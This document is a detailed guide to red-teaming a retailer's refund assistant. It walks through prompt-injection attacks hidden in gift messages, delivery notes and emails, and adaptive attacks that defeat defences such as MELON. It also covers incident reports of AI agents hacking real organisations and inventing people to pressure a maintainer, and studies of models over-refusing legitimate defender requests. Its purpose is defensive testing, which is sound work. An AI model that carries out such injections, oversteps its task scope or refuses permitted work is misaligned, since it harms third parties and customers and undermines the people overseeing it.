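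Reading the logs revealed the mistake. All 91 supposed refusals contained the same error text and arrived in about half a second, while real replies took between two and five seconds. In one run, Claude had already spent four turns probing and attacking the server when the "refusal" appeared. Erdem withdrew the 42% figure.

About two in five attacks failed because the data centre was busy, and an attacker could have retried them at a quieter time. If the figure had not been corrected, a reader could have credited those failures to Claude's safeguards. The retailer could make the same mistake. If the assistant replies that it cannot process a refund, it may be applying the policy, or the refund tool may be down.

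*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when the model explicitly declines because the action would be harmful or against the rules. A model that says it lacks the right tool, and then describes how to carry out the action, has not refused by this definition. The study separately checks whether the model called the tool, since a model can fail to carry out an action it did not refuse.

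Even with no outages or missing tools, the count depends on how the answers are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) had a model answer 50 requests 100 times each and scored the same answers by three methods. The share of requests with at least one successful answer was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the method. The method that gave 100% checked answers against a list of refusal phrases and counted any answer with none of them as a success for the attacker.

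### Refusing people who ought to get help

Models also refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, because the organisers had sanctioned the exercise and the students were the defenders. The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B at 6.6%. All three models are now old.

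Security vocabulary made a large difference. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those without them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack, but none of those about reading logs. (The word "refused" is generous here. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by matching patterns in the text, and their total includes vague replies that avoided any usable detail.)

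The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the exercise's defending team or otherwise claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students who made such claims may have been asking for more sensitive things, but when the researchers rewrote the refused prompts without the claims, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks. In Erdem's study, there were no refusals in 400 runs that included a claim of permission. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't conflict, but a tester can't assume that stating a purpose will make refusals more or less likely.

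The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and security words are part of that resemblance. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the security words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models often failed to tell a defender from an attacker, though a high refusal rate might suggest that they can.

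*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03), although with only 21 models, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. On one benchmark, Airavata did far worse than Qwen-2.5-7B on both measures. It refused 40.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.8% for Qwen, and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones, compared with 0.16%.

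A tester should therefore send the retailer's assistant honest requests as well as hostile ones. An assistant that refused every message containing the word "refund" would produce many refusals, but it would be useless to customers who wanted a refund for a faulty coat. An attacker could also get past it by rewording the request as "money back".

### When a refusal is good evidence

Refusals are noisy for these reasons, but they are still some evidence of security. Depending on the model, between 72% and 82% of Larsen's requests got the same label in all twenty tries. Olmo gave no harmful answer to 82% of Angell and colleagues' requests, even after 10,000 tries.

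A refusal is evidence of security only to the extent that a secure system would refuse more often than an insecure one. Suppose a tester has either Llama-3.1-8B or Olmo-3-7B but does not know which. The tester sends it one of the 313 harmful requests, chosen at random, and takes the most probable reply. Llama avoids a harmful answer 98.4% of the time and Olmo 99.7% of the time. A safe reply is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely from Olmo, so it barely helps the tester tell the models apart, even though they differed enormously over 10,000 tries. A harmful answer would be about five times as likely from Llama, so one failure can be much stronger evidence than one refusal.

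Many refusals are stronger evidence than a few, provided that they come from the deployed system and cover varied wordings. Angell and colleagues found a way to get the same information from fewer samples. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled replies from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful reply, that reply counted as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their estimates on one set of requests also predicted the average and worst-case risk on held-back requests. This is the best case for refusals as evidence, but it treats them as measurements of a probability and requires access to the model's internals. The retailer rents its model, so it would have to ask the supplier to do the work.

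Refusals are also more informative when the harm would be in the reply itself. If the retailer worries that the assistant might insult a customer, a polite refusal shows that it did not do so on that occasion. If the retailer worries about losing money, the tester has to check the refund records, because the assistant's reply does not show whether the payment went out.

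## Preparing a penetration test of a live AI system

Before a tester can judge an attack by the refund records, the retailer has to define which refunds are improper and make sure that a successful attack won't pay out real money. It should settle the definition before any results come in, because a team that has just seen its assistant refund a coat returned on day 33 may be tempted to excuse the refund by deciding that the thirty days started later than everyone had assumed.

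### Two workflows and an unfinished standard

Allahbakhsh and colleagues define a penetration as induced behaviour that violates an objective, and they base a six-step method on that definition. Before attacking, testers define the system's operational objectives, map the behaviour that the model controls, identify where an attacker could influence it and write down what counts as failure. They then run the attacks and report the evidence. The paper illustrates the steps with an invented example rather than a real system, so it gives no evidence that they find more weaknesses than other methods.

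OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance (learning about the target), attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence (whether an attacker's influence lasts), impact assessment, reporting and remediation. This is closer to a conventional penetration test than the six-step workflow is. At the retailer, an instruction saved in a customer's delivery notes might affect the assistant every time it opened that order. A team following the six-step workflow could easily forget to check for this, because the workflow has no separate step for persistence.

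The six-step workflow has a separate step for failure criteria, but OWASP's eight phases do not. A team can combine the two by writing the criteria during OWASP's planning phase. In that phase, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust, teams define objectives, assemble the right skills and set rules.

A buyer may also see references to ISO/IEC 42119-7, a planned international specification for red teaming AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* became an approved work item in April 2025, which means that a committee has agreed to write it, so nobody can yet claim to have followed the finished version. Its scope includes definitions, attack vectors and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. An overview in the same series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), has already been published and applies an existing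 family of software-testing standards to AI.

### From objectives to failure criteria

An objective must be specific enough for testers to tell when the system has violated it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject "the assistant should be trustworthy" for this reason. They require that their alert-sorting assistant not downgrade or close a serious incident without a human analyst's confirmation.

The retailer's first two objectives are that the assistant gives no refunds outside the refund policy and never reveals one customer's details to another. It needs a third, that customers with a valid claim get their refund regardless of what anyone else writes. Otherwise an assistant that refused everybody would pass the test. An attacker could also deliberately get a valid claim refused. If the assistant consults earlier emails about an order, a stranger could pose as the customer and write that she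 has decided to keep the coat, and the assistant might then refuse her refund.

The testers then map what the model controls. The retailer's model chooses which order to look up, whether to call the refund tool, how much to refund and what to tell the customer, but it does not control the £200 limit. If staff approved unusual refunds after reading a summary written by the assistant, an attacker who could distort the summary might also obtain the approval. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat human oversight as a control that testers should attack, rather than as proof that the system is safe.

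Next, the testers list every place where an attacker can put text that the model will read, such as the chat window and the help-desk inbox. An order lookup is a less obvious example. It may return a gift message, a delivery note or a name that the customer typed at the checkout, and any of these could contain an instruction. NVISO adds images, audio, logs and plugins, and warns that such shifting boundaries make a test harder to scope.

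For each place, the testers record who could write there. An attack counts only if the assumed attacker could carry it out. Someone with a customer account can write a gift message but cannot edit the system prompt, so testers who obtain a refund by editing the system prompt have not shown that a customer could get one. That result might matter in a separate test of attacks by dishonest staff.

Each objective then needs a failure criterion that two people would apply the same way. "The assistant breaks the refund policy" is too vague, because the retailer still has to decide whether the thirty days start at purchase or delivery and what proves that a parcel came back. A usable criterion is that the payment ledger shows a refund for an order with no return scanned at the warehouse within thirty days of delivery. This criterion also covers cases where the assistant tells the customer it won't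 issue a refund but issues one anyway.

For the second objective, the retailer must decide how to grade the severity of failures. Suppose the assistant opens another customer's record but discloses nothing from it. Cartagena and Teixeira would count the lookup itself as a violation. The retailer could reasonably count it as a lesser failure and reserve the serious grade for cases in which an address reaches the wrong person, as long as it decides this before the test.

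Some results will fall short of a confirmed penetration, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues name several of these. A conditional penetration is an attack that works only with certain settings or permissions. Behavioural susceptibility means that an attacker has influenced the assistant's behaviour without violating an objective, for example by hiding an instruction in an email that makes it reply in rhyme. The retailer should still investigate such a reply, because an attacker might use the same method to give instructions about refunds.

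Testers first run the scenario without the hostile text, as a baseline for separating the attack's effects from ordinary mistakes. For example, if an assistant already refuses some valid claims in the baseline, its refusal of a valid claim after reading a stranger's hostile email may have nothing to do with the email.

### Production, a staging copy or the bare model

The retailer can let testers attack the system that customers use, a staging copy of it, or the supplier's model alone.

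| Target | Filters | Data | Permissions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Those that customers face | Real customers' | Real refunds and messages | A successful attack can do real harm |
| Staging copy | The same, if copied correctly | Invented | The same tools, connected to dummy services | It may differ from production without anyone noticing |
| Bare model | The supplier's, or none | None of the retailer's | None | It cannot show whether an attack would move money |

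The staging copy is the best place for most of the work on the retailer's objectives. It has an inbox and a refund tool, and nobody loses money when an attack succeeds. Before starting, the testers should check that the copy uses the same model version, system prompt, filters and permissions as production. Afterwards, they can confirm a few findings on production with their own accounts and orders.

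The bare model is still useful for trying out wordings cheaply. In its red-teaming guide, Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has testers try individual prompts before moving on to the entire system. But a supplier's tests of its model do not replace the retailer's. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires security testing before release and expects whoever operates the system to test it again before deployment. (HackerOne sells such tests.)

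Testers can also bypass the model and attack the code behind it. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending made-up tool calls directly to the layer that checks permissions. At the retailer, a tester would submit a £201 refund to the refund code, then a refund for a parcel delivered two months ago. The code would reject the first but accept the second, because the thirty-day rule exists only in the system prompt. A few such calls can show what the assistant could do if an attacker gained complete control of the model.

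#### Why a report has to name the configuration

An example from September 2026 is the testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI tested the model before its public release, with its cyber classifiers (filters designed to block hacking) switched off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the tests took place inside a simulation, where the model could attack software outside the scope of its task. The model completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% and zero for two older OpenAI models.

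AISI measured the 29.2% on the model without its filters, so the figure does not estimate how often users of the public product would see such an attack. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop this behaviour. AISI also warned that the model might have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Testing with the filters on, however, might have shown only that they worked, not what the model would do if they failed. A company choosing a product and a laboratory studying a model need different tests, and neither can tell from the percentage alone which one AISI ran.

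AISI's later test of the same model as an attacker needed a longer list of conditions. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all twelve of its completed runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven of its own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats: the models' safeguards were off, a Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and no security team was responding to the attack.

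The test also had a misconfigured router, which let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking in from outside, and AISI said that they had in effect started from a position of "assumed compromise". The success rate alone therefore overstates what the models achieved. Other conditions may have lowered the result, since AISI noted that larger budgets or human guidance could have improved it.

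The retailer's report should likewise list the model version, the system prompt version, the filters, the tools and their permissions, and every difference between the staging copy and production.

### How much the testers may see

Testers can work from outside, as a customer would, or the retailer can show them its instructions, code and logs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. White-box access is full access, including the weights and the ability to train the model further.

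The case for outside testing is stronger than that paper's title might suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system under audit and how it would behave in practice. Black-box access also works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. When an auditor needs deeper access remains an open question.

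In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need information and time as well as access to the model. They propose three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They link these levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without saying what this means in practice. Evaluators can have very little time. For example, two outside evaluators, including the UK's AISI, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

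Testers with more access should miss fewer weaknesses and raise fewer false alarms, because understanding the set-up lets them debug and rerun their tests. More access also creates risks. A tester who learns how to get past a filter could leak the method, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what each tester needs.

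They study the worst a model can do, which the filters on a released product can hide, so they treat those filters as an obstacle. The retailer wants to know whether an attacker can get past the filters, so it should leave them on for the main test.

The retailer cannot give testers the weights, because it rents the model. It can, and probably should, give them the system prompt, the refund code and the logs of every tool call, since a real attacker may have months to work out by trial and error what a tester could read in an hour. Attacks based on these documents may be unrealistic because outsiders don't have them, so testers can study the refund code for ideas but have to deliver the attack through the chat window, an email or another place that the assumed attacker could reach. If an attack depends on the exact wording of the system prompt, the testers should say so in the report and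 check whether a customer could extract that wording.

Limits on how many messages a customer may send can also prevent testers from making enough attempts. The retailer can lift these limits on the staging copy, as long as the report records the change.

### When a test reaches real people

An attack on the retailer's production system could refund real money or send one customer's address to another. A tester who gets the assistant to reveal a real address has already received personal data he had no right to see, even if he deletes it at once. The attack may also affect other companies, including the model's supplier, the payment processor and the couriers.

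The danger grows when the attacker is itself an AI agent. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet. The models had tools and a target, and nothing blocked them from reaching systems outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in early August that two testing bodies had found further cases.

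One of the two was AISI, which had left the internet connected on purpose so that models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

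The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Nobody was watching the evaluation itself for this kind of behaviour, and AISI discovered the actions only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI then contained them within about an hour.

The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. In several runs, an error in the task also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. Clearer instructions would probably help, but they are not enough to contain an agent. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. In the September simulation, GPT-6 Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets even after AISI had told it that only listed, local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to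 use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A test team that uses agents should ensure that only a person can grant permission.

AISI's remedies are mainly technical. It now allows internet access only when there is a reason for it. It is also adding finer controls on network traffic and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and is checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way. The Zero Energy test ran with the internet off, so its misconfigured router distorted the starting conditions but did not connect the models to anyone else's systems.

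The retailer can apply the same approach by assuming that every attack will succeed and asking what would happen next. On the staging copy, the refund tool should write to a dummy ledger with no connection to the payment company. Outgoing emails should go to a mailbox only the testers can read. Customer records should be invented rather than copied from the real database with the surnames removed. Even small traces can be informative. AISI found in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its sandboxes, or sealed test environments, could identify the organisation by name and infer who one of its operators was.

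When testers confirm a finding in production, they should use goods they bought themselves, small amounts of money, and a refund that the finance team has agreed to reverse. They should stop as soon as a real customer's data appears, and keep no more of it than they need to report the problem.

### Authorisation and records

A conventional authorisation lists the computers, applications and accounts that testers may attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would also list the behaviours that testers may try to induce. The retailer's permission to test "the help-desk application" leaves it unclear whether testers may send deceptive emails, plant instructions in gift messages or trigger a refund. If the letter doesn't mention these attacks, cautious testers will leave them out, even though they are the ones most worth trying.

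The retailer can authorise attacks only on what it controls, which does not include the supplier's servers. Hostile prompts sent through the supplier's service may also breach the contract. The retailer should therefore get the supplier's agreement in writing. Otherwise, the supplier might suspend the account during the test, which would also take the real assistant offline if it used the same account.

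The scope should list what the testers will leave out. OWASP's testing guidance recommends setting minimum coverage in advance and reporting untested threat categories as findings. If nobody has time to test photographs attached to emails, the retailer should know that before it reads the results.

For each attempt, the testers record the conditions as well as the reply. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the model version, system prompt version, tool permissions, sampling settings, retrieved material, output, tool calls and final state of the record the attacker wanted to change. Errors from the supplier's service need their own label. Erdem's withdrawn figure of 42% refusals came from a program that had no such label.

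Testers also have to restore the system to the same starting state after each attempt. At AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so the later runs were no longer separate trials. At the retailer, a hostile delivery note left over from attempt 12 could cause the improper refund in attempt 13, and the refund would appear in the log under the wrong attack.

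### The retailer's plan on one page

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective 1 | No refunds outside the policy. **Failure:** the ledger shows a refund for an order with no return scanned within 30 days of delivery. |
| Objective 2 | No customer's details reach anyone else. **Serious failure:** an invented address, phone number or purchase from another customer's record appears in a reply or email. **Lesser failure:** the assistant opens the record but discloses nothing. |
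| Objective 3 | Valid claims are paid whatever a stranger writes. **Failure:** in 20 runs with a stranger's email on file, at least 8 more claims go unpaid than in 20 runs without it. |
| Assumed attacker | A customer with an account, or a stranger who can send email. Neither has a staff login. |
| Entry points | Chat, email text, delivery notes and gift messages. Photographs and courier updates are untested. |
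| Target | A staging copy with production's model version, system prompt, filters and tools, holding 40 invented customers and 200 invented orders. |
| Access | Testers may read the system prompt, refund code and logs. Attacks go in only through the listed entry points. |
| Containment | Dummy ledger and mailbox. The only outside connection is to the supplier's model. |
| Permission | Signed by the head of customer service and the supplier. It covers deceptive messages, planted instructions and dummy refunds, and excludes the supplier's servers. |
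| Stopping rule | A named engineer watches the test and shuts it down if real customer data appears or anything reaches an outside system other than the model. |
| Records | Full settings, input, reply, tool calls, ledger entry and errors for every attempt, with a reset after each. |

The threshold for the third objective is a count because the assistant may occasionally reject a valid claim by chance. A gap of eight in twenty would be hard to explain by chance. For the first two objectives, one successful attack is enough, since a single refund for a coat that was never returned is a loss. Once an attack has worked, the testers repeat it to find out how often it succeeds.

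## Choosing the attackers: fixed prompt lists, people and automated systems

The retailer's plan defines where attacks may enter and what counts as a failure, but somebody still has to write the attacks. The retailer can run a list of prompts that others have already written, hire testers to invent new ones, or use an automated attacker, which is usually a language model that writes attacks and revises them when they fail.

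| Source of attacks | What it finds best | Can someone else repeat the test? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Known weaknesses that have come back | Yes, if they have the list | It misses new attacks, and defences come to fit it |
| People | New kinds of attack, including ways round a business's own rules | They can rerun the attacks, but not the search that found them | Results depend on who took part and how hard they tried |
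| Automated attacker | Many working versions of an attack | Roughly, if they have the same attacker and settings | It may refuse the job or chase its score, and the strongest ones are private |

### Fixed lists and the defences that fit them

A fixed list suits regression checks, which test whether a change has brought back an old fault. Suppose testers once got a refund by hiding an instruction in a gift message, and the retailer fixed the problem. The retailer can then send the same message after every update. Because the input never changes, if the attack works again, the cause is probably the update rather than a more skilled tester.

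Fixed lists can also show large differences between models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a public contest and ran them against fifteen models. About 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Many attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same model that the attacks had worked on in the contest, so a regression check needs to try each attack several times.

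The results also depend on where the attacks came from. On that list, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The list included attacks that contestants had made against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none made against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Those attacks made up at most about a seventh of the list, so they probably don't explain the whole gap, but any system newer than the list it is tested on has this advantage.

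A public list can mislead a buyer even more. The organisers kept most of the attacks private to prevent misuse and published 95 that had succeeded against Qwen. None of the 95 had worked on any closed model in the study. If the retailer's assistant ran on one of those closed models, it would probably get a perfect score on the published attacks, and the retailer would learn almost nothing from the test.

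Developers can unintentionally fit a defence to a fixed list of attacks, either by training a model on published attacks or by adjusting a system prompt until every attack on the list fails. For example, the retailer might tell its assistant in the system prompt to ignore instructions in gift messages. The assistant could then pass the regression check but still be vulnerable to the same instruction in a delivery note.

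The best evidence of this problem comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests used fixed prompt lists or weak automated attacks that were not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

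| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
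| A filter that looks for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Above 80% |

The percentages are shares of test cases, except for Data Sentinel, where the figure is how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The researchers give a direct comparison for three of the defences on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

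The successful attacks show why the fixed ones had missed so much. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. One attack presented the hostile action as a step that the user's request required, so repeating the request did not stop it. MELON runs the agent a second time with only a request to summarise what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. An attacker who knew this wrote instructions that took effect only when the agent was not summarising.

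Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort a typical attacker would need. They allowed themselves plenty of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, and gave the search attack the filters' confidence scores. The benchmarks also differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The researchers still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. All twelve defences try to make the model behave well or to spot an attack in time. CaMeL and the retailer's £200 cap instead limit what the model can do, and the results are not evidence against that approach because none of the twelve defences uses it.

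### What people find

The largest of the public contests, run by the security company Gray Swan on its website, lasted from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and offered $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, such as a medical assistant disclosing another patient's records.

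About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded. The paper reports a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because it counts user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. If the retailer's assistant is similar, its testers should spend more time on emails and gift messages than on the chat window.

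Many attacks also worked on models other than the ones they were written for. One template, with only the harmful request changed, produced violations for 58% of the tested behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a similar model elsewhere and send the retailer only the finished version.

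Dziemian and colleagues analysed a later contest on the same site, with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. This time an attack had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants also beat Opus in the fewest scenarios, 13 of 37.

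Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus. A list for testing an assistant built on a strong model should therefore include attacks that have beaten strong models, since even thousands that have beaten only weak ones would add very little.

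The contestants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text was inserted, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But they could plant only one piece of text, and the agent had only one turn to act on it, whereas a real fraudster could write to the retailer several times.

Results from human attackers are also hard to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. The most widely successful template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks that used it came from one person. If that person had not taken part, several models might have looked safer.

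Results were similarly uneven in the contest that Nasr and colleagues held for their study. Contestants attempted one task with and without the PromptGuard filter. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make a model that much easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who was attacking and how much practice they had. In a similar pair of challenges, MELON cut the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode from 11.1% to 0.4%. Contestants eventually beat MELON, but it made them work much harder on that task.

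The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are particularly useful for models that already resist known fixed attacks. Gray Swan now holds them regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as their developers ship them, which is closer to what the retailer needs to know about its own assistant.

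Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contests succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They took this as a sign that human red teaming might be close to its limit. That conclusion seems premature, because contest attacks carried over to a new model are a fixed list, and the figure doesn't show what the same people could do with a month to attack that model.

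### How an automated attacker works

An automated attacker proposes an attack, runs it against the target, judges the result, revises the attack and tries again. At the retailer, the attacking model might write an email about a late parcel with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. A program delivers the email to the staging copy. The ledger shows no refund, but the log shows that the assistant looked up the order before declining. The attacking model reads the log and tries again, perhaps claiming that the courier needs the refund before it can release the parcel. The loop ends when the ledger shows an improper refund or the attempts run out.

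An attacker learns little from a ledger that shows only success or failure, so many systems also score near misses. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Kurakin and colleagues gave 0.4 points for getting the agent to call the right tool and up to 0.6 for the correct details. An attacker can learn to raise such a score without doing any damage. One attacker in Nasr and colleagues' work did this by repeating a phrase over and over. The retailer should therefore use the score to guide the search but check the ledger to determine whether an attack worked.

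Besides searching, some attackers learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attacks and so makes similar attacks more likely. Another method uses the target's weights to calculate which changes to the text would make an attack more likely to succeed. The retailer cannot use that method on a rented model, and Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable.

#### Three hours with Llama Scout

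*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that runs this kind of loop for a human operator. The authors work at Dreadnode, a security company that sells access to the platform. The operator typed what to test in plain English, and the agent chose the methods, wrote the code, ran the attacks and compiled the results. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout, covering 68 goals and 7,727 individual tries. The paper reports an attack success rate of 85%.

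That rate matches 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks, but the same results include 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. If each finding is a separate attack, at least 152 findings must be attacks that the model refused, which is also the number of findings graded as low severity. Counting only full jailbreaks, the rate is 59.5%. Even this figure depends on the judgement of one model, Kimi K2, which both wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

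The target was also fairly easy. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The agent used three of its more than 45 attack methods, and the researchers say that a comprehensive test would take days. They also tested whether a bare model would write harmful or biased text, not whether an assistant would misuse its tools.

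The researchers say the agent turns weeks of work into hours, but they did not have a person do the same assessment by hand. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends heavily on context, and new kinds of attack. His opinion carries some weight because he has a reason to favour the agent, but nobody has measured the difference.

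Sometimes the attacking agent refused the job because its underlying model classified the operator's goal as harmful, which is why the team used Kimi. These refusals, like service errors, need a separate label so that they aren't counted as attacks the target resisted.

#### Developers that attack their own products

OpenAI has used automated attackers to test a deployed product, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages and click on things for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacker to hijack this agent. The attacker could try an attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before committing to it. One attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the email caused the agent to send the user's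 resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. Outsiders cannot repeat the work, partly because OpenAI does not show them the agent's full reasoning. The retailer's own testers would also lack access to the full reasoning if the retailer's supplier keeps it private.

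OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attack on a live system similar to the retailer's assistant. The target was an AI agent that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker, GPT‑Red, received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could see which tools the agent called. It then achieved all three of its aims against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Limiting how often customers can write to an assistant gives little protection from an attacker who can practise elsewhere.

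OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is an improvement against GPT-Red, but a defence can be overfitted to one attacker, as it can to a fixed list of prompts, so testing with a different attacker would give better evidence. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. Contestants had used a very similar attack in the spring of 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* described it that July.

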